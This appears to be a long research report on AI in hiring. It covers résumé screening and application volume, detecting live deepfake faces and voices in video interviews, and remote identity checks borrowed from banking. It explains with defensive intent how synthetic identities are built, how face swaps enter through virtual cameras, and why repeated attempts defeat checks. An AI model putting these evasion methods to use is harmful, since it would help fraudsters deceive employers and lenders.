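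They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, using an open-source program that scores how closely a résumé's words match the advert. The employer and half the applicants had GPT-4o, and the other half had no AI. For a design job, the scheme raised the share of qualified people accepted from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the halves from 27 points to 1. For a project-management job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the half without AI used GPT-4o mini instead, the gap was small before the scheme and hardly changed with it.

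The guarantee depends on AI changing only style. If a chatbot has invented a past job, the employer's rewrite will improve the wording of the false claim. The employer's model might also add false claims. The scheme deals with unequal writing help among honest applicants, but it doesn't reduce the number of applications.

### What has happened to volume and accuracy

Application volumes rose steeply after 2021, but sources disagree about whether they are still rising. In Perry's data, applications per hire rose from 121 in early 2021 to 319 in late 2024, then fell to 291. But Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) reports that the software company Workday found a median of 69 applicants per filled job in October 2026, up from 58 a year earlier.

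AI is only part of the reason. Perry describes the mood among employers in 2021 as "hire at all costs", so these comparisons start from an unusually good time for job seekers. More people also seem to be competing for each job, according to LinkedIn's figures. Job seekers now send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the number of applicants per American vacancy has doubled since spring 2022.

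Employers have responded with more automation. HR Dive reports that 93% of recruiters in a LinkedIn survey planned to use more AI in 2026, and Perry says rising application volumes led to new screening tools, including one that Ashby sells. The evidence that screening makes people send more applications is weaker. It rests mostly on Chait's account and on the incentives that self-preference creates. The closest to a direct test is a study by Wiles and Horton, which, according to Pagan and colleagues, found that giving both sides of a market generative AI increased the number of applications without improving matches.

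Perry's figures on accuracy conflict. The share of interviewed candidates who receive an offer has risen above its 2021 level, to 7.3% for technical jobs and 10.4% for business jobs, which would suggest that employers are choosing better people to interview. But employers also interview about 17.6 people per technical hire, up from 11.6. Both can be true only if more candidates turn down offers or the two figures cover different sets of jobs.

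Data on what happens after hiring are no clearer. HR Dive reports figures from the recruiting-software company Employ, in which the share of new hires still employed after three months fell from 93.9% in 2024 to 84.6% in 2025. First-year turnover also fell, from 23.7% to 12.1%. The two 2025 figures can't describe the same people, because the first means 15.4% left within three months, which is more than the 12.1% reported for the whole first year. Opinions are inconclusive too. About 49% of hiring managers say AI has improved the quality of candidates, but only 21% of recruiters are very confident that their systems aren't rejecting qualified people, according to Axios.

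The growing share of hires who applied on their own initiative counts against a collapse in accuracy. In Ashby's data, that share rose from 38% in early 2021 to 52% in early 2026, while referrals and candidates approached by recruiters each fell to about 17%. If employers could no longer find good people among the applications, they would probably rely more on referrals.

The evidence shows that employers and applicants are both automating more, and each side's automation plausibly drives the other's. It doesn't show that employers now hire worse people.

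### Where escalation slows down

Some tactics help applicants less once they become common. In experiments by Baxi and colleagues, adding self-promoting text to a résumé helped less as more applicants did it. Employers on Freelancer.com also gave less weight to tailored cover letters once software could write them.

Software that tries to detect AI-written text is more likely to prolong the contest. An applicant can run a draft through a similar detector and have a chatbot rewrite it until it passes. Even a perfect detector would be little use in hiring. CharityJob found that 64% of candidates had used AI for an application, so among 1,000 similar applicants the detector could flag as many as 640, most of them honest. It would also clear someone who had invented a career without using AI. Cohen and colleagues assume that employers can't tell whether AI has edited a résumé.

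Platforms can instead ration something that applicants value. Greenhouse lets each job seeker mark one vacancy a month, across all the companies on its platform, as their "dream job". Because they can mark only one, the choice shows real interest without requiring a fee or much time. Job seekers have made nearly half a million such applications, and Chait says these applicants are hired at about five times the usual rate. Some of that difference must reflect who uses the feature and which jobs they choose, since people are likely to save their one mark for a job that suits them. Job seekers can also still send any number of ordinary applications.

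### Which checks repeated attempts can defeat

A check that seems reliable to each employer can still fail to stop someone who sends fake applications to many employers, because that person needs only one to get through. If a check stops 99% of fakes and each attempt is independent, at least one will get through 63% of the time in 100 attempts, and 95% of the time in 300. A North Korean facilitator who sends 100 applications a day would reach 300 in three days.

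Repetition works when attempts are cheap, when luck or small changes affect the result, and when a failure doesn't count against the next attempt.

| Check | What another attempt requires | Whether repetition helps |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé score or ranking | Another application, for cents or less | Yes, especially across many employers |
| AI-text detector | Another rewrite | Yes |
| Unsupervised test | Another run of an AI model | Yes, if AI can do the task |
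| AI interview | A person's time, or software that can take their place | Less, as long as a person has to attend |
| Supervised work sample | Travel and hours of a person's time | Very little |
| Past job confirmed independently with the employer | A different work history that is true of someone | Not for the same false claim |
| One priority mark a month | Another account | Only if people can open extra accounts |

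Rewriting the same résumé repeatedly soon reaches a limit. Cohen and colleagues found that a second rewrite changed little after the first. Applicants don't face that limit when they send the résumé to hundreds of employers, because each employer may use a different model, set a different threshold or compare them with different rivals.

A check against an independent fact is much harder to beat through repeated attempts. If a company has no record of employing someone, asking it a hundred times won't change the answer. A fraudster has to find a real person with a suitable history and then steal or rent that identity, which costs far more than ten cents. A supervised test is also hard to beat this way, because each attempt takes hours of someone's time.

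An employer can also let a rejected application affect later ones, for example by checking whether a new application uses the same phone number or device. Honest people sometimes share these too, so a match is a reason to look more closely, not proof of fraud. Both this check and the monthly limit on priority marks depend on knowing that two accounts belong to the same person. GitLab found a North Korean worker using 21 personas, who could have marked 21 dream jobs a month, one for each persona.

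## Detecting a false face or voice in a video interview

An applicant in a video interview can use software to change their face and voice. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* reports that suspected North Korean applicants have used live deepfake video in interviews. Some of their helpers also sign in to services where an AI runs a practice interview through the webcam. Okta, which sells identity software, can't see what the helpers do after they sign in, but suspects they are testing whether the false face passes as real.

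### How live alteration works

A live face-swap program finds the face in each webcam frame, generates another person's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into the picture. Firc, Drtil and colleagues say in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are enough to do this. Other programs change only the mouth to match new speech, or animate a still picture using someone else's movements.

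Voice conversion reproduces one person's words in another voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains that most systems first extract what the speaker is saying and then generate it again in the target voice. A live system can look only a fraction of a second ahead, so it keeps most of the speaker's rhythm and pauses. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that this timing makes converted voices convincing in conversation. Interviewers who listen for a flat, robotic delivery are therefore likely to miss them.

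Many checks for false faces deal with presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of a real camera. These checks can detect the edge of the paper, reflections from the screen or a face with no depth. In an injection attack, there is no paper or screen to detect because the false video enters the software in place of the camera's picture, often through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam. An employer could refuse all virtual cameras, but some honest people use them to add backgrounds or use better equipment.

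Asking the applicant to move doesn't solve the problem either. A prerecorded video can't respond to an unexpected request to turn left, but a live face swap copies the movements of the person using it.

### How well people spot fakes

The main recent experiments on people's ability to spot fakes used recordings, not live calls. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 automated detectors. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home, half of them face swaps, people were right 78% of the time and the detectors 54%, barely better than guessing. On better-quality YouTube footage, people were right 74% of the time and the detectors 61%. People's mistakes were mostly accepting fakes, while the detectors' were mostly flagging real videos.

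Two smaller studies suggest that people miss slightly more than a quarter of fake videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of fakes, and were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 viewers accepted about 27% of manipulated clips as showing the person named. Photographs are harder to judge, and people in *Is this real?* did no better than chance on pictures of faces. A recruiter therefore probably learns little by studying a profile picture.

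People have become more suspicious of voices without getting better at catching fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2% of fake voices, about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 64.1% of real ones, down from 72.7%. Some of that decline may have come from the two studies using different recordings of real voices. An interviewer who judged voices this way would doubt more than one in three honest applicants. Players learned the right answer after each round, which interviewers rarely do, yet their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15.

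People may do worse in real interviews than in these tests. Müller and Choong's players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and listening for fakes was their only task. An interviewer also has to follow the answers and think of the next question. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that testing voices outside their everyday setting overestimates people's ability to detect fakes. But unlike the players, an interviewer can ask the applicant to do something.

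Combining several people's opinions helped more than practice did. When Postiglione and colleagues averaged the judgements on each home video (about six), giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos, accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. An employer with several interviewers could ask each one to note any doubts about the face or voice before they discuss the candidate. The gain might be smaller, because colleagues on the same call would all experience the same frozen picture or poor connection.

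### Why passive detectors lose accuracy

A passive detector analyses the video or sound without requiring the applicant to do anything. It may look for a seam around the face, flicker between frames, unnatural blinking or a statistical pattern left by the generating software. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that each of these signs can disappear as generators improve, and that video calls can degrade the ones that remain.

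*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, including 45 hours of video. Three freely available video detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 on the tests in their original papers, but only 0.55 on the new collection, little better than guessing. The best commercial video detector reached 0.79 and was right 78% of the time. The test was hard because people tend to submit clips they can't judge for themselves. The commercial products tested were the versions available in December 2024.

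Training detectors on newer fakes helps. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the best of the three free detectors on part of their collection, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.63 to 0.82. A regularly updated detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) scored 0.915 on the collection's still images, slightly above the best commercial result of 0.90. But *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that video detectors still generalise poorly. Some that did well on general AI-generated video scored only around 0.5 on altered faces. An employer buying a detector should ask for results on live face swaps in video calls, because high scores on other kinds of fake are a poor guide to how well it detects them.

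Compression can also make detection less accurate, because video-call software saves bandwidth by discarding detail that a detector may depend on. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) describes a detector that measures how much a person's face, as described by face-recognition software, varies during a video. In a face swap, the variation tends to be unnaturally large or small. The detector was right 96.6% of the time on nearly three minutes of good-quality video. Cutting the bitrate (the amount of data per second) by a quarter reduced its accuracy to 71.6%, but retraining it with compressed examples raised that to 94.9%. Detectors trained only on other face swaps were also about ten percentage points less accurate on live ones, while one trained on live swaps reached 94.7%.

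The effect of compression varied in other experiments. Leading face detectors in *SynthForensics* (2026) lost 25 to 40 percentage points of AUC under heavy compression on one set of videos, whereas *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found average losses of about 2% to 8%. With suitable training, a simple detector in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) still had an AUC of about 0.96 on heavily compressed videos from an older collection.

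These results suggest that compression is an easier problem to fix than new generators. A developer can send known fakes through the main video-call services and train a detector on the compressed versions, but can't train it on the output of a generator that doesn't exist yet. King regards new generators as a fundamental problem for voice detection too.

### False voices on a call

Call software can remove signs of a fake voice while making the speech easier to understand. Noise suppression and echo cancellation change the fine detail of the sound, and compression changes it again. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by sending real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom.

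Xue and colleagues measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among real voices. Guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar recordings but 13.8% on calls. Detectors trained on eight existing public collections had rates of 34% to 49% on calls. The team then trained a detector on the same speech before and after transmission, so that it learned to rely on features that survive a call. This cut the rate on calls to 6.8%. At that cut-off, an employer would still wrongly flag about seven of every 100 honest people it interviewed.

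A synthetic voice isn't proof of fraud. King notes that people with motor neurone disease use synthetic voices to speak. An employer whose software flags a voice should ask the applicant about it before drawing any conclusion.

### Asking the applicant to move

An employer can ask an applicant to make movements that might cause a visible fault in a false face. Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions with their own face and 12 with a false one, using the face-swap programs DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. The researchers chose false faces that matched the volunteer's gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch often spoils the swap.

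Participants began each session by sitting still for two seconds. The software then prompted them to perform five, six or nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering an eye, or covering the mouth while turning. A passive detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video throughout. Its AUC was 0.878 for the still segment and 0.988 for the average across the requested movements.

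Movement may not explain the whole improvement, because the second score uses footage of several actions and the first uses only two seconds of footage. Averaging over more footage makes a score more reliable even if nobody moves. No single type of movement produced a score close to 0.988. The comparison would have been fairer if the volunteers had sat still for as long as they moved.

| What the volunteer did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
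|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two of these at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of the differences from sitting still are within the margin of error. The exception is that covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect. The volunteers used a FaceFusion setting that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered, so there may have been less for the detector to find. Firc and colleagues did not run FaceFusion without that setting, so they can't be sure this is the reason. With eight comparisons in the table, one could also look significant by chance.

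The software typically took about a second longer to confirm that a volunteer had completed an action when the face was false, though the difference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds across the six people. Average response time alone separated false sessions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.732. The delay was most revealing when the volunteer had to cover part of the face, so that request still helped somewhat to detect FaceFusion. But part of the delay came from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, and a faster computer might shorten it.

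The full system combined the detector's results with a requirement to finish every action in time. It missed two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few errors, the true rates could be very different. If every session were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.3% to 10% for missed attacks and 3% to 26% for rejected genuine sessions.

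The uncertainty is greater still because the 108 sessions came from only six people. If all four rejections involved the same person, the system accepted five volunteers every time and repeatedly rejected the sixth. All six belonged to one broad ethnic group and recorded in good daylight, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would treat people with other skin tones or in poor lighting. The researchers also excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time, and didn't count how many there were. Counting those sessions as rejections would raise the false rejection rate if the people were honest, and lower the share of attacks missed if they were impostors.

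The experiment makes a reasonable case for combining a detector with several random movements. It can't tell an employer what error rates to expect.

### Testing the usual advice

Recruiters often hear that they can expose a deepfake by asking the applicant to turn their head or put a hand in front of their face. *Deepfake Jobseekers Are Here*, a recruitment blog post, recommends both and calls audio lag a major red flag. Firc and colleagues' figures come from software that examined every frame, so they don't show whether a recruiter would notice anything wrong.

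Turning the head is the best-supported simple request. It gave higher scores than sitting still against both programs, although both differences were within the margin of error. Smiling or raising the eyebrows made little difference.

**Covering the face** is less dependable. In an interview that Fortune (2025) describes, the request worked only because the applicant refused. The interviewer, Moczadło, asked him twice to hold a hand in front of his face and ended the call after he ignored both requests. An applicant whose software can handle a hand in front of the face could comply, which might wrongly reassure the interviewer. An honest applicant may also refuse because the request seems strange or because of a disability, so it helps to explain the check in advance and offer an alternative.

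Interviewers are unlikely to detect a false face or voice by **looking for lag**. King cites claimed delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds for two live voice-conversion systems, which are short enough for normal conversation. An extra second before an applicant completes a movement is easier to notice, but a slow connection or an unfamiliar language could also cause it. Timing is more useful to software that has measured many honest people on the same system.

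**Asking a local question** tests the applicant's story, whether or not the face is real. The weather question at The Markup worked because the applicant's answer was far off, but someone with a chatbot listening to the call could get the right temperature in seconds. A question about private shared knowledge is a stronger test. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* reports that one such question stopped a caller impersonating a Ferrari executive. An employer has no shared history with a new applicant to ask about, but a former colleague of the real person might.

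Advice about particular gestures can go out of date within a few years, or as soon as a program adds a feature. An earlier study, using face-swap tools from around 2022, found that asking people to put a hand over their face was effective. In 2026, Firc and colleagues found that this request worked less well against FaceFusion than having the person sit still. In December 2025, Fortune published a researcher's forecast that software would soon generate entire video-call participants live. Such software would leave no join between a false face and a real hand. Impostors can also read the published advice and practise, so employers who use these checks should choose movements at random and test them regularly against current software.

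### Whether an alarm changes the decision

A detector can do well in tests and still fail to keep an impostor out. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* distinguishes two reasons for this. The first is a gap in external validity, where results on test videos may not hold for new deepfake generators and real calls. The second is a gap in consequential validity, where a correct alarm may come too late or nobody may act on it.

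Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 false faces in tests but only 70 of 100 on real calls, and recruiters follow up half of its alarms. The employer would then stop at most 35 of the 100. If recruiters followed up every alarm, that maximum would double to 70. If the detector instead caught 90 on real calls but recruiters still followed up only half of its alarms, the maximum would rise only to 45.

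The researchers measure timing by the decision margin, the time of the decision minus the time of the intervention. A positive margin means the warning came early enough. The margin can be very short in payment fraud. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes a finance chief in Singapore who transferred about $500,000 after a Zoom call in which every other participant was AI-generated. Employers usually have more time. If an interview takes place on Monday and the offer goes out on Friday, a warning on Tuesday leaves three days. A warning after the new employee has received a laptop and passwords is too late to prevent access, although it may limit the damage.

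With this extra time, an employer can record the interview with the applicant's consent, run more than one detector afterwards and have several people review anything suspicious, instead of relying on a warning during the call. The employer's response to an alarm matters more than the exact score, since some alarms will be wrong, and most may be if fakes are rare. An alarm should lead to a check that doesn't depend on the video, such as arranging to meet or contacting the person the applicant claims to be at an address the employer found independently. A request to attend in person was enough to end the Tokyo attempt.

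*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends measuring the share of attacks a defence stops and the share of honest interactions it leaves undisturbed. It also recommends a comparison group without the defence, because some attacks would fail anyway. The researchers have not yet shown that their proposed framework improves prevention.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would pass a stand-in who uses their own face and voice. If Pindrop's small sample is typical, three-quarters of applicants with North Korean links use no deepfake in live interviews. To catch them, the employer has to verify who is being interviewed and check that the same person later does the job.

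## Checking identity with the methods banks use

Banks routinely open accounts for people their staff never meet. The law requires them to run KYC ("know your customer") checks first, and software companies sell tools for doing this remotely. Employers can buy many of the same tools. How much the tools would help depends on what the impostor has faked. Banks have had particular trouble with synthetic identities, which mix real and invented data.

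### How an invented person gets a credit record

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of Sam, a married 30-year-old copywriter whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old. His name and date of birth are invented, his documents are forged, his address is a post-office box, and his social-media photos show other people.

The first lender will probably refuse Sam because he has no credit history. But the lender's enquiry causes a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, to open a file in Sam's name. Later lenders can find that file, which makes him look more real. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves a loan or a card, then repays on time for months or years so that the credit limit rises. ID Analytics, a fraud-data company, estimated that for nearly half of synthetic identities,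 fraudsters speed this up by paying someone with good credit to add the identity to an account. Eventually the fraudster borrows up to the limit and disappears.

A victim of ordinary identity theft usually notices quickly and complains. Sam's fraud is harder to notice because his bills go to his post-office box, and the true owner of his number is usually someone who seldom checks their credit, such as a child, an elderly person or a prisoner. In the Boston Fed's 2025 interview *Synthetic identity fraud*, payments-fraud specialist Mike Timoney says a child's number can be in use for 14 or 15 years before the fraud is discovered. The owner may then have to prove their identity to a credit bureau that already associates the number with Sam.

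ID Analytics estimated that banks' models for catching ordinary identity theft also failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it identified as potential synthetic identities. An employer who bought a similar product could get a reassuring result for Sam, because he has a credit file and nobody has reported his identity stolen.

### How large the losses are

In the best-known early estimate, the consulting firm Auriemma attributed 20% of American lenders' credit losses in 2016 to synthetic identities. That came to $6 billion, at an average of $15,000 per case, which implies about 400,000 cases and total credit losses of $30 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the 20% share, and would have been $3 billion at 10%.

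The share is hard to establish because, when a debt goes unpaid, the lender has to work out whether the borrower was invented or a real person who ran out of money. Lenders record many of these frauds as ordinary credit losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud*. Organisations also defined the fraud differently, so the Federal Reserve published a common definition in 2021.

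Later estimates of losses differ by more than a factor of ten. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) puts losses in 2020 at $20 billion, but Timoney, who works for the same bank, recalls a figure of about $8 billion for around that year. According to Mitek's *What is synthetic identity fraud and why is AI making it harder*, the research firm Datos Insights estimates $1.8 billion for 2020, but counts only unsecured credit, such as credit cards. Some of the larger figures may include fraud against government benefit programmes, which many fraudsters switched to during the pandemic.

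Estimates of growth also disagree. Datos Insights estimates that losses rose by 63% between 2020 and 2025, to $2.94 billion, while Timoney's figures rise almost fourfold, to more than $30 billion. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* cites a report that synthetic identity fraud grew eightfold worldwide in 2025 alone. Losses probably run to billions of dollars a year, but we can't tell from these figures how much AI has added to them.

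AI can help with synthetic identity fraud. *What Is Real?* describes criminals using it to forge supporting documents, submit applications to many banks and imitate normal spending. Anthropic found someone who had used Claude to build parts of a synthetic-identity service. Timoney expects AI to increase fraud in general, but doubts that synthetic identities will become a bigger problem, because banks can use AI against them too.

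### Finding the claimed identity in records

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes the most detailed public rules for remote identity proofing in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). The rules are for federal agencies and the services that check identities for them, so a private employer doesn't have to follow them but can use them to judge a vendor.

The process starts with a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number such as a Social Security number. The service compares these with the records of the organisation that issued them, or with a regulated source whose data can be traced back to the issuer. It must also check that the person isn't dead. These checks catch carelessly invented identities and people using a dead person's identity, but not an impostor who has a living person's complete details.

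Sam is most likely to fail a check of whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong together. The Social Security Administration has offered this check since 2008 to subscribers who have the number holder's written consent. A 2018 law required an electronic version, eCBSV (electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification), which opened in 2020. A bank gets the customer's consent and submits the three details, and the service reports whether they match the agency's records. Sam's details don't match because the number belongs to a child with a different name.

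A match shows that the three details belong together, but not that they belong to the person who typed them in. eCBSV therefore catches synthetic identities but passes stolen and lent ones. It can also fail an honest person who changed their surname after marrying and hasn't yet told the agency. The 2018 law limits the service to financial institutions and companies acting for them, so an ordinary employer can't sign up. Some American employers make a similar comparison after the offer, when they check the right to work.

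Correctly answering a recruiter's question about a previous address does little to prove an applicant's identity, because personal details can be stolen and sold. According to the Federal Reserve, a stolen Social Security number sold for about $1 in 2019, and a bundle of name, number and account details sold for about $30. NIST bans services from verifying identity with questions about an applicant's personal history, although they may use such questions as an extra fraud check.

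### Validating the document

The applicant next photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document. Software checks the layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable lines. NIST also requires a check that the document is physically in front of the camera, because an applicant could otherwise submit an edited picture.

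NIST allows a document-checking system to accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. These limits follow an earlier US Department of Homeland Security test of 12 systems on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake identity cards. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, performance depended on the phone used and the state that issued the card.

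Ten per cent is a lenient limit, but many products may not meet it. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that Homeland Security tested seven document systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and only one met all the minimum standards. Microblink says that system was its own, and that it accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a forger was at least three times as likely to pass as an honest person.

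Even perfect document software would accept a genuine licence from someone who had stolen or borrowed it, so the next step compares the photo on the licence with the applicant's face.

### Matching the face to the document

Face-matching software measures how similar a selfie is to the photograph on an identity document. NIST requires it to match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the right person at most once in 100.

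Of the 16 face-matching systems in the 2025 rally, ten met the minimum standards. Three of the other six failed to match real people to their own documents more than half the time, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median system's rate of false matches was 11 times higher for demographically similar impostors than for random ones. Random impostors are an easy test, because someone choosing an identity to steal or rent can pick an owner of the same sex and a similar age and ethnic background.

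If a system wrongly matched one random impostor in 10,000 and was eleven times as likely to wrongly match a similar one, it would still wrongly match only about one similar impostor in 900. An impostor is more likely to get through by changing the photograph on the document, as one North Korean group did. The impostor's selfie then matches the photograph, so if the document check misses the edit, the face match provides no further evidence of identity.

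NIST also lets services compare the selfie with a photograph held by the authority that issued the document. This would expose the edit, but most private employers cannot access those photographs.

### Checking that a live person is present

A liveness check is meant to stop an impostor from passing as someone else by holding up that person's photograph or wearing a mask. Active checks require an action such as blinking or turning the head, while passive ones analyse an ordinary selfie or video. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the main testing standard, testers present fake faces to the camera and count how many the system accepts, then count how many real people it rejects. They report results separately for each kind of fake, so that good results against paper photographs don't obscure poor results against masks.

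The standard specifies how to test and report, but doesn't set a pass mark. NIST sets one by requiring services to accept fewer than 7% of impostors who present a fake. An employer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that it tested a product "to ISO 30107-3" without the results and the size of the test. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under the standard with 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people. Even if such a test had wrongly rejected none of the genuine samples, the true false rejection rate could be nearly 6%.

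Independent tests show large differences between products. Of the 12 passive systems the rally assessed, eight rejected few enough real people to meet the minimum standard, but only one stopped enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. Among the six active systems, one stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people. In Homeland Security's earlier test, the worst system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printed photographs, while the median was 2%.

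Vendors tune their systems assuming people will take reasonable pictures. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 634 volunteers, three models of phone and nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of real people, and the researchers counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

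| How the volunteer took the picture | Acceptable systems, out of nine | Real people rejected by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff helping | 7 | 1.4% |
| Office lighting, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 | 2.8% |
| Very low light, with staff helping | 1 | 5.4% |

The percentages come from a statistical model of all nine systems, and individual systems could do much worse. One rejected nobody in office lighting but 66% of people who used an iPhone in low light. On a Samsung phone in the same light, it rejected 4%. An honest applicant who does the check at home in the evening could fail, so employers should let people try again in better light or on another phone. The study didn't measure how many attacks the systems stopped, so a system that rejected few real people wasn't necessarily secure.

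### Checking that the picture came from a camera

A test with masks and photographs doesn't measure resistance to injection attacks, which bypass the camera. ID R&D, a vendor of liveness software, notes that NIST's evaluation of passive liveness checks left out injected images.

NIST's 2025 guidelines state that every kind of remote identity proofing is vulnerable to injection to some degree, and that liveness checks help but aren't sufficient. Services must use technical controls to detect virtual cameras, phone emulators, and phones with their built-in security restrictions removed. They must also examine all submitted pictures and video for signs of forgery, and in live video checks, staff must ask the person to make random movements. Services must test their forgery-detection software on known fakes and genuine material, and tell clients on request which fakes they used and how many the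 software missed. An employer buying an identity check could ask for the same information.

NIST's rules cover forged documents and false video whether or not AI made them, so a service doesn't have to prove that a suspicious picture is AI-generated before it acts.

The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, adds the injection tests that ISO/IEC 30107-3 lacks. It separates the route by which an attacker gets data into the system, such as a virtual camera, from the material sent along that route, such as a face swap. Testers try combinations of the two, which matters because a product may detect one common virtual camera and still accept the same false video by another route. The international standards bodies have been developing their own version, ISO/IEC 25456.

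In November 2024, eight months before NIST published its requirements, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially false identity documents. FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions, listed warning signs such as a customer using a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, or a profile photo that also appears in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* now warns that deepfakes can satisfy the identity checks for bank accounts, loans and credit cards.

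### Looking for reused devices, addresses and faces

A fraudster who passes all these checks once will often try again under another name. NIST recommends checking whether other applications came from the same device, whether the postal address is a virtual mailbox, how long the phone number or email account has existed, and whether the number has recently moved to a new phone.

A service can also search for the applicant's face among earlier applicants. This might have exposed the North Korean worker whom GitLab found using 21 personas, if the worker showed the same face each time. NIST allows at most one false match in 1,000 such searches. At that rate, an employer with 254 applicants per vacancy would get a false match about once every four vacancies, and a hiring platform that searched for a million applicants would get up to 1,000. A person must review a match before the service rejects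 anyone.

These checks work best against people who run many identities cheaply from one place. They miss an identity on its first use, and an organised team can give each identity its own phone and address. They can also flag honest people, such as a recent immigrant with a new phone number and email address.

The age of an account can still help detect synthetic identities. Timoney says invented people tend to lack depth, for example because they have no parents on record, while a real person may have had the same email address for 20 years. Fraudsters have responded by inventing parents too.

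### What the error rates add up to

The rally's results by step suggest where an employer should be most careful in choosing a vendor.

| Step | Systems tested | Systems that met every minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 1 |
| Face matching | 16 | 10 |
| Active liveness check | 6 | 1 |
| Passive liveness check | 12 | 1 |

Homeland Security withheld the vendors' names, although some of the successful ones have identified themselves. An employer considering any other product should ask the vendor for its results.

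Honest applicants are more likely to be rejected when they have to pass several checks. The following estimates assume that errors at different steps are independent. A service that only just met NIST's limits for documents and faces would reject 10% of honest applicants at the document check and 1% of the rest at the face check, or 109 of every 1,000. If an employer used this service on five honest finalists, there would be a 44% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. A service that combined Microblink's document check with Paravision's face matching and passive liveness check would reject about 37 of every 1,000 honest applicants, nearly all of them at the document check.

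NIST requires services to give people a way to challenge a failed identity check. It also recommends offering a trusted referee, a trained person who can look at further evidence when, for example, someone's documents show two surnames. Without something similar, an employer could lose a good candidate because a photograph was badly lit.

### Three levels of assurance

NIST groups its requirements into three identity assurance levels, so an organisation can ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

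| Level | Evidence | How the applicant shows that the identity is theirs |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document or account | For example, by returning a code sent to a confirmed phone number or address |
| IAL2 | Usually two documents or accounts, or one with the issuer's digital signature | By a face comparison, by signing in to a linked account, or by returning a code, which for stronger documents must go by post |
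| IAL3 | Builds on IAL2 | In person, with a trained member of staff who records at least one biometric, such as a face or fingerprint |

IAL1 is meant to stop automated mass applications and synthetic identities. IAL2 adds protection against basic forgery and theft of documents, and IAL3 adds protection against more sophisticated forgery and theft.

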